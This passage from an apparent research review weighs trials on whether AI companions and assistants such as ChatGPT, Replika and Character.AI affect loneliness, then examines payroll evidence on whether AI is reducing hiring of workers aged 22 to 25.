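De Freitas and colleagues also tested why the companion reduces loneliness. They assigned 1,381 people to the caring companion, a formal assistant or a chatbot that could only do things like arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the third. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. A statistical analysis suggested that this feeling explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. This finding is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the feeling of being heard.

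### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Feeling heard may not be enough over a longer period. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first term at university, when many people are lonely. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

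Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, according to UBC's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), although it put students in a less negative mood on the day. This fits the French result and that of De Freitas and colleagues, since people felt better straight after a chat without becoming less lonely over time.

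Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot never lets them give it. The trial didn't test this directly, because it didn't vary how much support students could give.

Another, simpler explanation is that the human pairs met in person at the start, according to Lila Metko's summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost. A student who has met her partner has an acquaintance on campus, perhaps someone to sit next to in a lecture, and that might reduce her loneliness whatever they text each other. A trial in which the pairs never met would show how much the texting itself helped.

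The researchers say the study doesn't show that chatbots are harmful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that AI companions might be more useful to isolated groups such as elderly people.

### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the commercial companion app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 American adults to talk to it or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent screenshots as proof, so the evidence of compliance is much better than in the French trial. Among the 155 people who finished, there was no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health.

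The chatbot group did report a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group. The difference had gone by the end of the third week. Loneliness depends partly on how much company people want, so a chatbot that made them want more without providing any would make them lonelier. Wanting more company could also reduce loneliness if it led people to go out and find it. Since the difference faded within a week and was one of many comparisons, it is weak evidence for either effect.

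People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on a separate social health questionnaire. Like the French participants who enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier on average, they were not reliable judges of how the chatbot had affected them.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Time with AI | Comparison | Loneliness in the AI group |
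|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube or a human stranger | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 15 minutes a day | A daily question about loneliness | Lower just after each session |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks of daily texting | A fellow student or a journal | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
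| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | A conversation a day for 28 days | Life as usual | Higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. Imagine a woman who rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 most evenings. After talking to a chatbot she rates it at 4, and by the next morning it is back to 6. A researcher who asks her straight after the conversation will find a large benefit, and one who asks about the past two weeks will probably find little or none. If the evening chats also lead her to drop a weekly dinner with a friend, her usual score may creep up to 6.5. All the results in the table could be true of her. Four weeks may also be too short to see the end of this process. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more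 than 2,000 adults for a year, and its results differed depending on how it measured loneliness.

The comparison matters as much as the timing. Chatting with an AI does better than sitting in silence, worse than getting to know a fellow student, and neither clearly better nor worse than a solitary task of similar length. Comparing it with a solitary task could hide some of the harm that the French trial found. If chatbots make people lonelier mainly by taking up time that they would have spent with others, ten minutes of Wordle might do the same. Both groups would then become slightly lonelier, and only a comparison with ordinary life would detect this.

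The smaller trials also couldn't have detected an effect of 0.06 SD. Li and colleagues had about 99 students in each group, and Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80. By a rough calculation that ignores starting scores, trials of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more. So their findings of no difference are compatible with the harm found in the French trial, and also with a small benefit.

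The right comparison for a government depends on the decision. A university with a budget for student welfare should give the most weight to Li and colleagues, because it could pair up new students for very little money. A health ministry considering whether to recommend chatbots to the general public should give more weight to the French trial.

### A pilot with no comparison

Some public programmes have already started. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness, but mentions no comparison group, so something other than the chatbot may have caused the decline. People often join such a programme at a bad time, for example after a bereavement, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. Participants who weren't benefiting may also have dropped out, which would make the result look better.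 Any visits or phone calls from staff could have reduced loneliness too.

In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the comparison group's loneliness fell by 4 points between the second day and the fifth, although these people only answered questions about how lonely they felt. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have seemed caring. If a pilot had given these same people a chatbot and had no comparison group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

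Older people who live alone may be among those who would benefit most, as Dunn suggests, and they may have fewer dinners with friends for a chatbot to displace. None of the trials here tested this. A programme with more applicants than places could test it cheaply. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 chatbots, the agency can allocate them by lottery, survey everyone after six months, and then offer chatbots to those who missed out.

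## The Stanford experiment: taking AI away for two weeks

Whereas the French trial added personal conversations with AI to people's days, a team led from Stanford University paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI in the summer of 2026. Most of them used it mainly for work and errands, but those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for one day, and they saw more of other people. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. The effect is small, though, and the evidence is fragile.

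If they are right, laws on AI companions deal with only part of the problem. A rule for companion chatbots doesn't apply when an office worker asks ChatGPT, instead of a colleague, to fix a spreadsheet formula.

Lead author Dora Zhao said the team took AI away instead of introducing it because assistants were already so common that she wanted to know what sustained use does (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). Her team's paper adds that people who have never used AI are getting harder to find.

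### How the researchers kept people off AI

The team recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They screened 7,900 Americans and accepted only those who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, browsed mainly in Chrome, and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

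The comparison group also takes a break from AI, an idea the researchers borrowed from a study that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. Everyone signs up for a break and installs the same software, so participants are less able to guess what the researchers hope to find. They may also be less likely to drop out if they have been given something to do.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect someone using another company's assistant on their phone, so the researchers relied on people to report that themselves. Among those who finished the two weeks, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their assigned break. Those who did received $80 for the long break or $5.71 for the single day. OpenAI helped fund these payments through a research grant but had no role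 in the study's design or the decision to publish.

### Less lonely but no happier

The researchers measured loneliness and well-being five times between the start and the end of the break, and asked shorter questions about mood, work and socialising on most other days. The table shows how much the changes differed between the groups.

| Outcome | Two-week break compared with one-day break | Statistically significant? |
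|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 SD higher | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 SD higher | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | 0.15 SD higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher | Just missed |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 SD higher | Not on average, but the gap widened |
| Time spent working each day | 0.05 SD lower | No |
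| Emotional state and broader well-being | No detectable difference | No |

The gap in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day. People may need a week or so to replace the time they had spent using AI with other activities, in which case a shorter break would have had a smaller effect.

Some people hope that AI frees up time to see friends. If it did, people without AI should have worked longer hours and socialised less, and they did neither. But the researchers measured hours, not output. Someone who normally writes six reports a day with ChatGPT may have written only four without it and still gone home at the usual time.

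### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues suggest that small requests for help bring people together, and that AI removes the need to make them. For example, a man who wants to know how his mother makes lentil soup can get a good recipe from ChatGPT in ten seconds. Without ChatGPT, he might ring her and end up talking for half an hour because she also wants to talk about his sister.

At the end of the break, some participants described doing almost exactly this, for example by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. The researchers used software to sort the two-week group's written answers into themes. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7%, or about 20 participants, explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Others credited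 more free time and less time on their devices (9.2%), or being more present in conversation (8.5%). Both of those explanations might apply equally to giving up video games.

The 7.7% figure is probably too low, because people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. But the researchers analysed only the two-week group's answers, so we don't know how many people in the one-day group would also have said they had been more sociable over the fortnight.

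The team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much the break increased socialising after one week, and how much less lonely people were at the end if they had socialised more after one week, then multiplied the two. This gave a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 SD through time spent socialising (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057), roughly a quarter of the total effect of about 0.10 SD. A separate calculation gave 0.054 SD through satisfaction with social contact (0.010 to 0.104), roughly half of the total. The two can't be added together, because people who see more of their friends also tend to be more satisfied.

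Random assignment supports only half of this calculation, because nobody was randomly assigned to socialise more. A participant whose best friend moved back to town in the first week would have socialised more and felt less lonely with or without ChatGPT, yet the analysis would count her as evidence for the mechanism. Satisfaction has a further problem, because being dissatisfied with one's social contact is very nearly the same as being lonely, so we would expect one to predict the other.

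Chow, Deng and colleagues (*AI-Induced Social Erosion*, 2026) tested the mechanism more directly, though only with imagined tasks. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing a task due the same day, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and to rate on a 5-point scale to what extent they would seek a named colleague's feedback. AI lowered the ratings by 0.24 points on average. The drop was 0.41 for brainstorming, 0.26 for checking a piece of work, and 0.12 for looking up information, which was not statistically significant. Participants said they didn't like to bother colleagues with that last sort of question anyway.

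That pattern is slightly at odds with the lentil soup story, since looking things up is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT. It suggests that at work, AI displaces conversations about ideas more than it displaces questions of fact. The office workers were also predicting what they would do in an imaginary office, and people don't always act as they predict.

Chow and colleagues also found that people were more willing to ask for help, by 0.31 points, when the imagined AI conversation took place in a shared workspace where coworkers could see it than when it was private. By a rough calculation from their averages, willingness was about 0.4 points lower with private AI use than without AI, but only about 0.1 points lower with visible use. Participants explained that coworkers would already know the background and could see that they had tried. A firm could test this by moving AI use into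 shared channels for half its teams and comparing how often people in each group message each other.

AI can also lead to more human contact. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with the AI were more likely to have the conversation.

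### How much weight the result can bear

If the two-week break had no effect on loneliness, chance alone would still produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100. The usual cut-off for significance is 5 in 100, so the result is significant, but not by much. The researchers had chosen two main outcomes in advance, loneliness and emotional state, but did not adjust for testing both. The simplest adjustment would double the 3 in 100 to nearly 6, which is above the cut-off. Their preregistered analysis would have compared only the first and last surveys, but they used all five. They report that the preregistered analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction, but with a result this close to the cut-off, a similar estimate could miss it.

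The true effect is also more likely to be smaller than 0.10 SD than larger. As Dolan points out, the researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.30 SD. Surveying each person several times made the trial more precise than that implies, and a rough calculation gives a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. But if the true effect were 0.05 SD, the estimate would be statistically significant only if chance had pushed it up to about 0.09 SD or more. Results that only just pass the significance threshold therefore tend to be overestimates.

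Unusually, more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the long-break group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group had so little money at stake. The one-day group therefore lost about 37 more people than it would have at the other group's rate. If those 37 people's loneliness had fallen by half an SD more than everyone else's, losing them would make the one-day group look about 0.07 SD lonelier, which is most of the reported effect. If they had instead fared worse than the others, the true effect would be larger than reported. The researchers' corrections assume that people who left resemble people who stayed with similar recorded characteristics, and nobody can check that.

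The experiment excluded anyone who wouldn't stop using AI for $40 a week. A freelance translator who would lose a client without ChatGPT would have refused, and so might somebody who confides in it every night. Without AI, these people might have regained the most human contact, or they might have been miserable. The results describe people who can give up AI fairly easily, and governments shouldn't assume they apply to people who can't.

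Zhao and colleagues also checked whether some participants benefited more than others. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer became less lonely when they stopped using AI, which the team attributes to AI having become part of their routines. But the number of minutes people spent on AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited. If AI displaces human contact by taking up time, or by answering questions that people would have asked each other, heavier users should have benefited more from stopping.

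Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. That figure comes from 442 of the original 625 people, and its confidence interval is wide (roughly 0.03 to 0.30), so there is no reason to think the effect had grown. The two-week group also reported using AI much less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the fortnight than before the study, or about five fewer minutes a day, but this varied a lot between people.

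The records cover only ChatGPT and only about half the participants, so a modest reduction in use might not show up in them. But if people's use had more or less returned to normal, something else must explain why they were still less lonely. They may have kept up a habit that began during the break, such as a weekly lunch, or their answers may have been unreliable. People who had just been paid to give up AI for two weeks may have wanted to believe that it changed them, and people who overestimate how much they have cut down might also overestimate how much better they feel. The lack of any change in emotional state is evidence against a general good feeling about the experiment, because pride or gratitude for the $80 should have improved people's mood as well.

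### A year with Character.AI

Two weeks is too short to show whether displacement builds up. Counting how much people talk to one another won't show it either, because conversation was declining long before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in total. To separate AI's effect from that trend, researchers have to follow individuals and see whether heavier AI users fare differently.

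*Living with AI Companions*, by several of the researchers who ran the Stanford experiment, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and personas that other users have created. About a year later, it surveyed the 439 who could be reached and were willing to take part again. It recorded how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. It measured well-being with six statements, only one of which was about loneliness.

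Heavy users mostly stayed heavy users. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for earlier well-being and later use. They did find an indirect link through time spent with other people. People whose chatbot use was one SD above average at the second survey spent about 0.15 SD less time with others in person, and people who spent one SD less time with others had well-being about 0.15 SD lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.02 SD. Even among the heaviest 2% or so of users, two SDs above the average, this link would account for a difference of only about 0.05 SD.

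According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. The estimates don't support this very well. For intensity of use, the part of the link that ran through in-person contact was 0.02 SD, and the part that didn't was 0.06 SD. The second estimate was three times as large, and although it wasn't statistically significant, that doesn't show the true value is zero.

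A larger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, with a single question, so they measured contact, current chatbot use and current well-being on the same day. A man who felt low and turned to a chatbot because his closest friends had moved abroad would give the same answers as a man whose chatbot use drove his friends away. The researchers also tested their results using simulated figures for chatbot use at some point between the surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. That is what one would expect if chatbot use and low spirits tend to occur together and neither does much to cause the other later.

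Losing 63% of the participants also matters, although most of them had stopped using Prolific. People who returned had started with lower well-being than those who didn't, and had used chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction among the Character.AI users was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but much of the fall may come from who returned, because the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. The researchers adjusted for this in their main analysis, but they acknowledge that they can't remove bias from things they didn't measure.

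Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, the study has no comparison group of people who never used the chatbot, so it can't show whether the average Character.AI user is worse off than she would have been without it.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn came closer to establishing the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months, including for company or advice on life decisions.

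Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they asked a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, the influence seemed to run in both directions. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader questionnaire on social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

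Dunn thinks the findings differ because the two measures capture different things. How isolated people have felt lately can change within a few months, while the broader questionnaire measures something closer to a settled view of themselves, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change. This is reasonable, and it fits the trials in the previous section, in which feelings changed more easily than anything lasting. But she offered this explanation after seeing the results. One of the two findings could instead be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

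Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers compare them with their own earlier answers, which accounts for differences that don't change, such as shyness. Folk and Dunn also asked about house moves, break-ups and other major events, which could have explained why heavy users were lonelier in the MIT and OpenAI trial. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups, at least, seem unlikely to explain the pattern.

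Slower changes are harder to rule out. A woman who starts working from home might begin chatting to an AI at lunch in the first month and only notice how isolated she is in the sixth. In the survey, her chatbot use would appear to come first, although working from home caused both. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but no one has run a year-long one, and it would be hard to keep people off AI for that long.

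The finding that holds on both of Folk and Dunn's measures is that lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. A doctor or school counsellor can use this without knowing whether chatbots do harm. If a patient mentions that he has started talking to an AI most evenings, it is worth asking him who else he talks to.

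## US payroll records and the hiring of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of whether AI is reducing employment, uses data from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations.

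"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a paper by three Stanford economists, suggests that young workers may feel the effects of AI first, just as foul gas affected the birds that miners took underground before it affected people. The payroll data are good evidence that the firms covered are hiring fewer beginners for office work, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

### What the records contain

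The researchers follow only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this rule, a new ADP client with 5,000 employees would be counted as 5,000 new jobs. This "balanced panel" covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. In an earlier version of the study, between 250,000 and 350,000 of them were aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey reached about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to compare young accountants with young cleaners reliably.

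The panel contains only firms that survived, most of them larger than average, so it doesn't represent the American economy as a whole. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by 6.3% in the panel and by 3.1% on all American nonfarm payrolls.

ADP also lacks job titles for about 30% of workers. Where possible, the researchers fill these gaps with the same person's title from another month. In the most exposed occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 12% when the gaps are filled and by 8% when they are not.

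### How the researchers score an occupation

The main exposure scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used a government database of the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. If bookkeeping had ten tasks, and four scored 1, four scored 0.5 and two scored 0, its score would be 0.6. The researchers studying the payroll records use the ratings made by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

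Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, dishwashers and plumbers, and the middle fifth includes nurses and truck drivers. The most exposed fifth includes customer service staff, accountants, software developers and chief executives.

A high score can't show whether AI replaces workers or helps them, so the researchers also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Claude itself sorts the conversations by how people use it. "Automating" use means handing over a whole task, or pasting error messages back until a program works. "Complementary" use means developing a draft together, learning something, or asking Claude to check one's work. An accountant who tells Claude to categorise 300 expenses is automating, but her use is complementary if she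 categorises them herself and asks Claude to look for mistakes.

### The six facts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues organise their results as six facts:

1. There is no widespread job loss. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen 19% behind, while experienced workers show no comparable gap.
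3. The gap is widening. On the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and not from more of them leaving.
5. The declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.
6. Employment has changed much more than base pay.

The sixth fact is weaker than it looks, because base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Firms are also slow to cut salaries.

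### What "19% below" means

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell because fewer young people joined than left or turned 26. This doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the counts for the two dates cover mostly different people.

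The gap also widens when young people choose one occupation over another, because one group shrinks while the other grows. Suppose there are 100 young bookkeepers and 100 young care workers, and then ten people who would have become bookkeepers become care workers instead. There are now 90 bookkeepers and 110 care workers. Compared with care work, bookkeeping is 18% "below where it would be", although the same number of young people have jobs as before.

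The real figures include some of this, though nobody knows how much. Of every 100 young workers in the panel in 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment of young people had fallen by only 2%. That is still poor, because employment grew in every older age group, including by 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds.

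### Fewer hires instead of more dismissals

A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. If it has 20 junior analysts, all under 26, and five leave or turn 26 each year, it must hire five a year to stay at 20. If it hires three, it will have 18 next year.

The researchers calculated hiring and departure rates from ADP payroll data by dividing the number of workers who joined or left a firm over twelve months by the number employed a year earlier. Since 2022, the departure rate for young workers has fallen in both the most and the least AI-exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. It should have risen if firms were dismissing young staff to replace them with AI. The gap that opened between the two groups after 2022 is mainly in hiring.

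A government that tracked only redundancy notices would therefore miss most of this, because the people affected are graduates whose job applications go unanswered, and firms don't have to report them.

### Automating against complementary use

The researchers compared occupations on both kinds of AI use at once. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds. The difference was close to zero among the over-50s. Complementary use had no significant association with employment growth among young workers, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

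Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment, and it is probably the best argument in the paper. Higher interest rates alone probably wouldn't make the harm to young workers' employment depend on how people use a chatbot.

The index records how people use Claude, but an employer deciding whether to hire may never have looked at Claude. People may hand over whole tasks mostly in occupations with a lot of routine work, which firms might have been cutting or sending abroad anyway. Some of the scores also rest on very few conversations. General maintenance workers, for example, rank among the occupations with the most complementary use, although hardly any of their repair work involves a chatbot. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little Claude use.

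### Why beginners might be the first affected

The researchers' explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which a textbook or manual can teach, better than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new accountant knows the rules for writing off the cost of a van over several years. Her manager also knows which client tends to forget about invoices and which tidy spreadsheets need a second look. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about accounting rules but none about that client, so it can do much of what the beginner was hired for, while making the manager faster.

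To test this, they had an AI model rate ADP's 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much each relies on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older people grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for young people was no longer significant, but the result for older people was. Jobs that rely on codified knowledge are largely graduate jobs, so the data can't easily show whether AI is replacing book-learning or something has gone wrong in the market for graduates.

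Employers seem to expect something similar. In the survey *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), the expected drop in hiring was significantly larger for entry-level staff, though firms may not act on these expectations.

If the explanation is right, firms face a problem that none has much reason to solve alone. People acquire tacit knowledge by spending a few years on the codified work. A firm that stops recruiting juniors saves money at once, and can hope to hire experienced people whom its competitors trained. If every firm does this, there will be too few experienced people in ten years. Even firms that want to train juniors know that those juniors may leave once trained. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that this risk may add to the fall in hiring. Governments already subsidise apprenticeships partly for this reason.

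### How the headline went from 13% to 19%

The headline has risen with each version of the study, but the researchers changed what it measures.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth with the least exposed, adjusting for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths with the other three, without adjusting for changes at each firm |

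The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* controlled for "firm-level shocks" by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a software company cuts all its hiring by a tenth because borrowing has become expensive, this method excludes that cut and measures only whether exposed jobs did worse than other jobs at the company. The new headline figure does not include this control. The researchers prefer it because it needs no modelling choices, and they report that the gap on this measure was already 15% in July 2025. On the same measure, the gap has therefore grown by four percentage points in eleven months.

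The November figure of 16% also slightly overstated the decline. It came with an estimate of 15 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. A drop of that size is a fall of 14%. The 16% seems to be the gap relative to the smaller group. If one group has 86 workers for every 100 in another, the second is 16% larger, but the first is only 14% smaller.

A more serious point is in the appendix of the August 2026 version, where the researchers applied the original method to the new data. Their old headline measure, the estimate for the most exposed fifth, fell by about half, from 11.7 log points to 5.3, and was no longer statistically significant. With looser rules about which firms to include, it was 6.8 log points and significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at 11 to 13 log points. The researchers attribute the change to improvements in how they match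 job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They accept that it raises legitimate questions about how much AI is responsible, and call the facts "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". The simple ratio is easier to understand and check. But the within-firm comparison was the study's best defence against the objection that AI-exposed jobs happen to be in firms that were having a bad few years, and it is now weaker than when the study became famous.

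### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make that objection in detail in *Looking for the Ladder*. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but others can examine the data behind their argument. They analysed 238 million American job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years that March.

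They also doubt that firms could have adopted AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a business version of ChatGPT, with assurances about data security, that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services over the next six months.

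Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a hiring freeze that treated all ages alike would still shrink the youngest group of workers most. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires and dismisses nobody. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, while the 25-year-olds turn 26, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, a drop of 25%. Every older group loses 100 people and gains 100 from the group below, so its size doesn't change. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, whereas junior ones should have fallen further if AI was replacing beginners.

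In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used another team's estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive on average. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 version, adjusting for interest rate sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. But Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same team's finding that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard, so the team's work doesn't resolve the dispute. Its estimates also come from before 2020 and reflect mainly industries that produce goods, so they may understate what happened to software and finance in 2022.

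In the within-firm comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier drop. A 2024 start fits the spread of AI in firms much better than an earlier one. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away," and the gap has continued to widen since interest rates peaked and began to fall.

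The ageing argument explains why young workers suffer most when hiring falls, but not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations, which must have another cause if interest rates aren't the reason. The researchers also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where firms recruit people of more varied ages. However, advertisements for junior and senior posts fell in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with their account. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since AI makes it easy to post vacancies that employers have little intention of filling, but it isn't obvious why this should affect junior posts more.

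If high interest rates caused most of the drop in hiring of young workers, hiring should recover as rates fall, and a government that steered students away from accountancy in 2026 could cause a shortage of accountants in 2030. If AI caused the drop, waiting for a recovery would leave several years of graduates unable to start their careers.

### Trends from before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed occupations was already changing unusually. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, because office staff could work from home during the pandemic while restaurants closed. This relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment then fell by about another 17 points.

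Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only a boom unwinding, it should have stopped at the level where the boom began. That is reasonable if the 2018–2019 level was normal. But the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT appeared, which counts against their argument. By a rough calculation from their figures, the relative position of exposed occupations fell by about 0.45 points a month before the launch and 0.40 points a month afterwards.

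Remote work is another possible explanation, because the jobs that people can do from home are often the ones that AI can help with, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Using professional profiles from social media, the economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found that the link with AI exposure remained, while the link with remote work did not. *Will AI Replace Juniors* cites another study, of workers aged 20 to 29, that found no significant link with AI after accounting for remote work and a recession.

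### Education: a rival explanation or part of the effect?

Accounting for education weakens the result more than any other adjustment. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 22- to 25-year-olds from 18 percentage points to 9, which is only marginally significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not significant.

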